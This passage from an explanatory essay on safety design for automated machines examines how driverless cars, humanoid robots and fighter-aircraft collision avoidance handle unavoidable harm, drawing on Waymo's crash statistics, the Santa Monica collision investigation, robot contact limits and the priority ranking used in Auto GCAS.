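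One reply is that the rules are only a minimum. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a way of driving. A company can install any planner, including one that minimises harm, as long as the planner stays within those conditions. An investigator can also tell from a car's log whether it kept its distance, but can't check whether the cyclist's chance of injury was really 40%.

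That is a good reason to want rules like these, but in the cyclist's case they exclude the less harmful option, so even a better planner couldn't choose it. Defenders of RSS have to argue that cars allowed to hit bystanders whenever their estimates favour it would do more harm overall than cars that aren't. They could be right, given how much a small error changed the Munich planner's choice, though with a difference as large as 40% to 1%, the estimates could be far off and still favour the same option.

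### A duty of care to everyone

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, has worked with colleagues at Ford on an alternative that starts from traffic law. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he notes that RSS doesn't explicitly deal with unavoidable collisions, and he thinks it's fair to ask what the car would do in one.

Gerdes proposes that an automated car owes a duty of care to all road users. The car must obey traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision, so it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If someone breaches their own duty to the car, it must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but it may not involve anyone else in the conflict. It doesn't compare the likely injuries of different people.

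Suppose an automated car is crossing a junction on green at 40 km/h when another driver runs the red light and is about to pass 7 metres in front of it. If the oncoming lane is empty, the automated car may steer into it. If the only way round would hit a cyclist waiting at the kerb, the car has to stay on course and brake. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it reaches the other car's path at about 20 km/h, nearly 0.2 seconds later than it would have without braking. If the other car is doing 50 km/h, it moves 2.5 metres in that time, which may be enough to get it out of the way.

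This seems fair to the cyclist, who obeyed the law and had nothing to do with the conflict. Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on them, and that nobody can calculate the outcome of a crash well enough to justify hitting a bystander. He adds that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

The result is harder to accept if two children are in the back of the car that ran the light. They broke no rule, but Gerdes's principle leaves them in the conflict because their driver did. The automated car owes them a duty of care too, and fulfils it by braking. But it may not steer into the cyclist to spare them, even if he would probably escape with a bruise.

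The principle also depends on somebody being at fault. Gerdes mentions that mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes can cause collisions for which no road user is responsible. In Kohler's case, the people around the motorist may all have done nothing wrong, so the motorist owes them all the same duty and can't fulfil it towards everyone. Sensors also can't establish with certainty that a lane is empty. If even a tiny chance that a motorcyclist is hidden there counted as involving him in the collision, the car could never swerve, so the engineers still have to choose an acceptable probability.

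### Waymo's injury record

A company that specifies safety through tests and rules should be able to show fewer injuries on the road. Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million driverless miles in five American cities up to June 2026 and compares them with estimates for average human drivers over the same distance. The numbers in the first two rows below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

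| Crashes in which | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 |
| A pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 |
| A cyclist was injured | 65 | 9 |
| A motorcyclist was injured | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo excluded motorways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also added crashes to the human total because American drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this addition, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

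The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so the figures don't show how Waymo's cars compare with NIEON on real roads. In an earlier edition of its data page, Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. It also says that it can't match the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. They have a point, but even if attentive people in new cars had only half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

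Waymo produced these figures itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison covering 2021 to 2024. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of automated vehicles' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But the crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

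Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, and they relied on Waymo for its mileage. Still, they used a different method from Waymo's and got almost the same figure for injuries. Neither comparison provides much information about deaths, because, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out, Waymo hasn't driven far enough to count fatal crashes separately.

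Of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, 88 were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Most of the 88 were therefore probably the other driver's fault. Under RSS, Waymo would not be to blame for those crashes, but a company that wanted fewer injuries would still ask whether its cars could brake earlier and more gently.

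### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no human driver hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened a federal investigation, reports that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queued at a junction and crossed quickly in front of it. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

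Waymo said that its car detected the child at once and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her. It also said that a fully attentive human driver in its peer-reviewed model would have hit her at about 23 km/h (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). An impact at 10 km/h has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 23 km/h, so on these figures the collision was much less severe than it would have been with the human driver.

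The comparison is plausible. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², the car would need to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to account for the whole difference. But Waymo's comparison apparently puts the human in the same place at the same speed, so it tests how well the car reacted, not how well it had been driving beforehand. With the same braking and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a car travelling about 2 km/h slower would have stopped just in time, ignoring the girl's own movement. The modelled human would have had to be driving at about 20 km/h to stop in time, and some parents do drive that slowly past a row of double-parked cars outside a school.

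NHTSA opened its inquiry to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that time of day, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave there, including whether they keep to the speed limit. The agency will also look at what the car did after the impact. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and, unlike Cruise's car, stayed there until a remote worker had called emergency services and directed it to the kerb. The NTSB's investigation was still under way in March 2026.

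KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* found one earlier case in federal records of contact between a Waymo car and a child. Two cases are too few to calculate a rate of contact with children.

Some dangerous driving never appears in injury figures. Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to Infobae, Koopman warns that overall safety figures can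 serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

### When one network does the driving

Some companies, including Tesla, now train a single large neural network to turn camera images into a driving path. The network may have no separate step for classifying a pedestrian or scoring a swerve, and engineers can't print out its score for each path as they can with the Munich planner, but they can still check what the car does.

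RSS is useful because its conditions apply to the car's behaviour, whatever software produced it. A small separate program can measure the gap to the car in front, calculate *d*, and take over the brakes if the gap is smaller than *d*. *Slow Down, Move Over* mathematically proves the rules for following and for oncoming cars, and uses the same models to help keep a car safe while it is running. It treats the two situations separately because it assumes that a car stops completely before it changes direction.

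These proofs are about distances and speeds that the car still has to measure. If the checking program gets those measurements from the same network that drives the car, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. To prevent this, a company would need to give the checking program its own sensors or software.

Waymo can also compare its software with NIEON without knowing how the software works inside. If a network gets through 3,000 simulated conflicts without a serious injury, its true failure rate in similar conflicts is probably below 0.1%. This is weak evidence about conflicts unlike those in the test, and Waymo picks its conflicts for variety, not according to how often they occur. Engineers have to repeat the whole test after every round of training, since new examples of motorway driving might change how the network behaves near a school.

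A tester could check for the kind of hidden preference that killed Ursula in *STET*. The German and European rules forbid a car to weight people by personal characteristics, but nobody can search a network for a line of code that does so. The tester can instead run the same scene twice, once with a child in the road and once with an adult, and repeat this in 1,000 different scenes. If the car hits the child in 60 of them and the adult in 40, something is wrong, but the cause may only be that the network detects small people later. Repeating the test with a short adult would help to distinguish a detection fault from a preference.

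When a check fails while a car is driving, the car needs a simple fallback. RSS uses braking, which suits a car because it can stop in most places without falling.

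## Machines that cannot simply stop: walking robots and fighter aircraft

A factory robot arm is even easier to stop than a car. Its base is bolted to the floor, so cutting the power makes the arm brake or coast to a halt and stay there. Ding, Cui and colleagues explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) that machinery safety standards assume this. Engineers call an immediate power cut Stop Category 0. In Category 1, the machine keeps its power until it has come to a controlled halt, and in Category 2 it keeps its power afterwards too.

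A worker triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a sensor triggers a protective stop, for instance when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across an opening. Ding and colleagues at Siemens rely mainly on the protective stop because a person in danger may not reach the button. After either stop, someone must reset the system before the machine may move again.

Such systems can be very reliable. In a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop, the part that detects the button press fails dangerously about once in a billion hours, and the part that processes the signal about once in 200 million hours. Once the signal is processed, two redundant switches cut the power.

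### How hard a robot may press

Some arms work next to people without a fence, so designers also need limits on contact. According to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from the American automation association A3, the 2016 specification for such robots is based on the principle that incidental contact must not cause pain or injury. A robot may squeeze the breastbone with a pressure of up to 120 newtons per square centimetre and the chest with a total force of up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. The force limit for the face is 65 newtons.

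The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that tested 29 areas of the body on 100 people. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, from the German accident insurers that commissioned the study, defines the pain threshold as the point where a growing sense of pressure first becomes pain. According to DGUV (2024), the limit is the 75th percentile of these thresholds. Taken literally, this means that a squeeze at the limit would have begun to hurt three quarters of the subjects, which doesn't quite fit A3's principle.

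The limits for impacts have a weaker basis. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* traces them to surveys of earlier literature. Impacts need separate limits because people can take a much harder bump than a squeeze, as Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots says in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. She also asks whether a weak robot is still acceptable if it is holding a knife. Testers therefore measure the robot together with its tool and workpiece. The requirements for this kind of work are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, but the Danish Technological Institute still tests against the limit values in ISO/TS 15066, according to its *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*.

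These limits set how much harm is tolerable for each part of the body, and they are the same for everyone. A designer can test an arm against them without deciding whose injury matters more. If the arm exceeds a limit, the designer can slow it down, pad it or put it behind a fence.

### A robot that needs power to stand

Most of this fails for a two-legged humanoid robot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and weight as 66 kg. A humanoid may topple when it loses power, even with every joint locked.

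A rigid pole of that height, tipping over from a lean of five degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 25 km/h. That may be long enough for an alert adult to step back, but not for someone kneeling with their back to the robot. If the robot came to rest with its full weight on a person's chest, it would press with about 650 newtons, more than four times the limit.

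Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still and balancing, which requires the software that may have just failed. They built a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a small cube between two places. When someone broke the light curtain or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot was also meant to stand still if the connection failed.

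The team could assess everything up to the command with existing standards, but could not give a failure rate for the robot's response. The robot's onboard computer was not designed for safety functions. The team tentatively compared the response to Stop Category 1, although a robot that needs power to stay upright seems closer to Category 2. If the robot fell in one stop out of 1,000 and workers stopped it ten times a day, it would fall about once every 100 days, however reliable the light curtain was.

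### Four ways to make a humanoid safer

When a person comes close, a humanoid can freeze, kneel, step away or, if it is already falling, try to choose a direction.

| Option | What the robot has to sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Whether both feet are on firm ground and its balance is steady | It may be in mid-stride, with one foot in the air |
| Kneel | Whether the floor is clear where its knees will go | It may lose its balance on the way down or trap a foot |
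| Step away | Where everyone is, including people behind it | It may step into somebody it has not detected |
| Choose a direction of fall | That it can no longer recover, and who is within its own height in each direction | Every direction may be occupied |

Whether a humanoid robot can freeze safely depends on when it tries. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a G1 could stop safely from its present position. A safe stop meant reaching a stable stand with both feet on the ground and both arms raised, without a fall or a forbidden collision. The researchers simulated stops from moments recorded during the robot's normal work. Since most of these stops succeeded easily, they concentrated further simulations on borderline cases. This reduced the number of dangerous moments that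 the network wrongly classified as safe, for the same amount of simulation.

The robot can also use this estimate before anyone presses a button. If the probability of a safe stop falls below a threshold, it stops while it still can. With a threshold of 0.99, it would interrupt its work often, but with 0.6 it might wait until a safe stop was only slightly more likely than not. Sun and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. They also limit their method to a known task and environment, so its estimates are less reliable when a visitor walks in.

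Prather and Keller give an example of what a standard might contain. When someone comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot would put both feet down, hardly move, and position itself to fall away from the person if the power failed. They add that the movements a robot makes to keep its balance, such as swinging an arm or taking a sudden step, can also be dangerous.

"Fall away from the person" is a good rule when only one person is nearby. If people are standing in front of the robot and behind it, it may be able to fall sideways. But if a nurse is in front, a patient is behind and there are walls on both sides, the robot faces a harm dilemma, and the rule doesn't determine which way it should fall. The study group surveyed people about how a robot should balance risks to itself against risks to people nearby, and received 50 responses. The survey didn't cover how to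 balance the risk to one person against the risk to another.

### What falling robots have learned to protect

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events, compared with 15 for blows from a robot's arm or torso. Six events happened as a robot stopped or restarted. These counts don't show how often humanoids fall per hour of work.

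Most recent research on falling tries to limit damage to the robot. In *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one program predicts when a fall has become unavoidable, and a second then takes control and makes the robot fall in the way that damages it least. The researchers tested it on a real G1. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a robot's priorities differ from those of people, who protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm. A commercial robot with one broken wrist has to stop work and wait for repair.

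That aim could be dangerous near people. A person is softer than a concrete floor, so a robot trained only to reduce its own damage might learn to land on someone if its training included people. Designers would have to include harm to bystanders in its score and decide how to weigh it against an expensive repair.

Robots can steer a fall, at least in limited conditions. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes earlier methods that turned the robot to land on a safer part of its body, though they relied on simplified physics and hand-designed movements. Prather and Keller suggest testing a rule about falling away from people by pushing the robot and checking whether it falls in the intended direction. Such a test would need many falls, because a robot that fell the right way 300 times out of 300 could still have a true rate of about 1% for falling the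 wrong way.

Padding does not require a robot to decide which way to fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a humanoid called PM01 fell after slipping, tripping over obstacles or losing power. A soft covering reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure by 79%, from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. This is good evidence that the covering protects the robot. But 10 megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, over eight times the limit for a person's breastbone. A human body would give way more than a floor does, so the pressures on a person would be different and still need to be measured.

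### A standard for robots that balance

No safety standard yet covers these machines properly. BSI, the British standards body, says the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't deal with robots that have to balance. The International Organization for Standardization is therefore drafting ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. The draft was under committee review in 2026. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

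The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. An employer there can train staff, mark out a zone wide enough to contain a fall and keep everyone else away, which a family can't do in a kitchen. Robots outside industry come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, and a revised version is awaiting approval. Prather and Keller found that the 2014 version calls for minimising the danger of falling but relies on stability tests designed for wheelchairs.

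### An aircraft that pulls itself up

A fighter aircraft can't stop in the air. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) briefly takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground, perhaps after fainting or becoming disoriented.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes how the system works. The system compares the aircraft's position and speed with a stored map of the terrain. It reduces the terrain ahead to a simple profile by keeping only the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over now, allowing for a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at 5 *g* and a climb. If that path comes too close to the profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

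The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system may act only if it is reasonably certain that it will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing crashes thus comes last among the system's priorities, whereas Asimov ranked rescue above obedience. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that pilots will switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. An unnecessary pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. Suppose a system that intervenes early would prevent 98% of crashes when switched on, but 30% of pilots switched it off, while one that waits longer would prevent 95% and only 2% switched it off. The first would prevent 69% of crashes overall and the second 93%.

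### The last possible moment

The second requirement pushes the intervention as late as possible, and the third means that it must not come too late. With speed *v*, dive angle γ and a pull of *n* times gravity *g*, an aircraft at constant speed loses this much height while pulling out:

*h* = (*v*²/*g*) × ln((*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1))

The table uses a speed of 200 m/s (720 km/h), flat ground, a 5 *g* pull and one second for the delay and the roll.

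| Dive angle | Height lost in the first second | Height lost while pulling up | Lowest height at which to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 234 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 480 m | 654 m |

A system that always took over at 654 metres would save the pilot in the steep dive but interrupt the one in the shallow dive 4.2 seconds early. Skoog therefore measures the margin as the number of seconds the system could delay the recovery without the aircraft hitting the ground. His test plan began with at least 4 seconds to spare and went no lower than 1.5.

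Auto GCAS waits only as long as is safe and then pulls up hard, whereas Uber's car waited a full second even when there was no time to spare. A pilot who accepts a later rescue in return for fewer interruptions is also risking mostly his own life rather than a pedestrian's.

### Aircraft saved and lost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots lost consciousness in May 2016 on a training flight with his instructor, an Air Force major. Both men said one of them would have died without the system, according to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*.

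The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of deaths in the F-16 and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The 11 rescues don't confirm the second figure, because that would require a count of aircraft that hit the ground with the system on. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions in the newer F-35 over the fleet's lifetime.

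The system had already saved a test aircraft in 1995, but the Air Force did not begin installing it across the F-16 fleet until autumn 2014 (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). Years of testing, which included more than 2,500 automatic recoveries, gave the designers good evidence that it would do no harm, but pilots without it remained at risk during the delay. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven crashes and five deaths since the start of his project that the system could have prevented.

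### Why a fixed order works in the air

The ranking works partly because the ground doesn't move and the Air Force has a map of it, so Auto GCAS doesn't have to classify obstacles or predict their movement. One manoeuvre, pulling up, is nearly always right, and it usually takes the aircraft away from people on the ground as well. The designers never had to rank one person above another, because only the people in the aircraft are normally at risk.

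A single manoeuvre can fail in a narrow valley, where the aircraft may not be able to climb over the slope ahead but could still turn. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* examines a version with several escape paths. The order of the requirements can stay the same in this version, because all the paths are meant to protect the same pilot.

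Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, which is to be combined with Auto GCAS. Suppose that one jet is about to hit a ridge, and pulling up would give it a 30% chance of hitting a second jet above. If the first jet doesn't pull up, its pilot will certainly die. Pulling up reduces the expected number of deaths to 0.6, assuming a collision would kill both pilots, but it gives the second pilot, who was in no danger, a 30% chance of dying. The designers would have to specify whether "do no harm" forbids the manoeuvre because it endangers the second pilot or permits it because fewer people would probably die.
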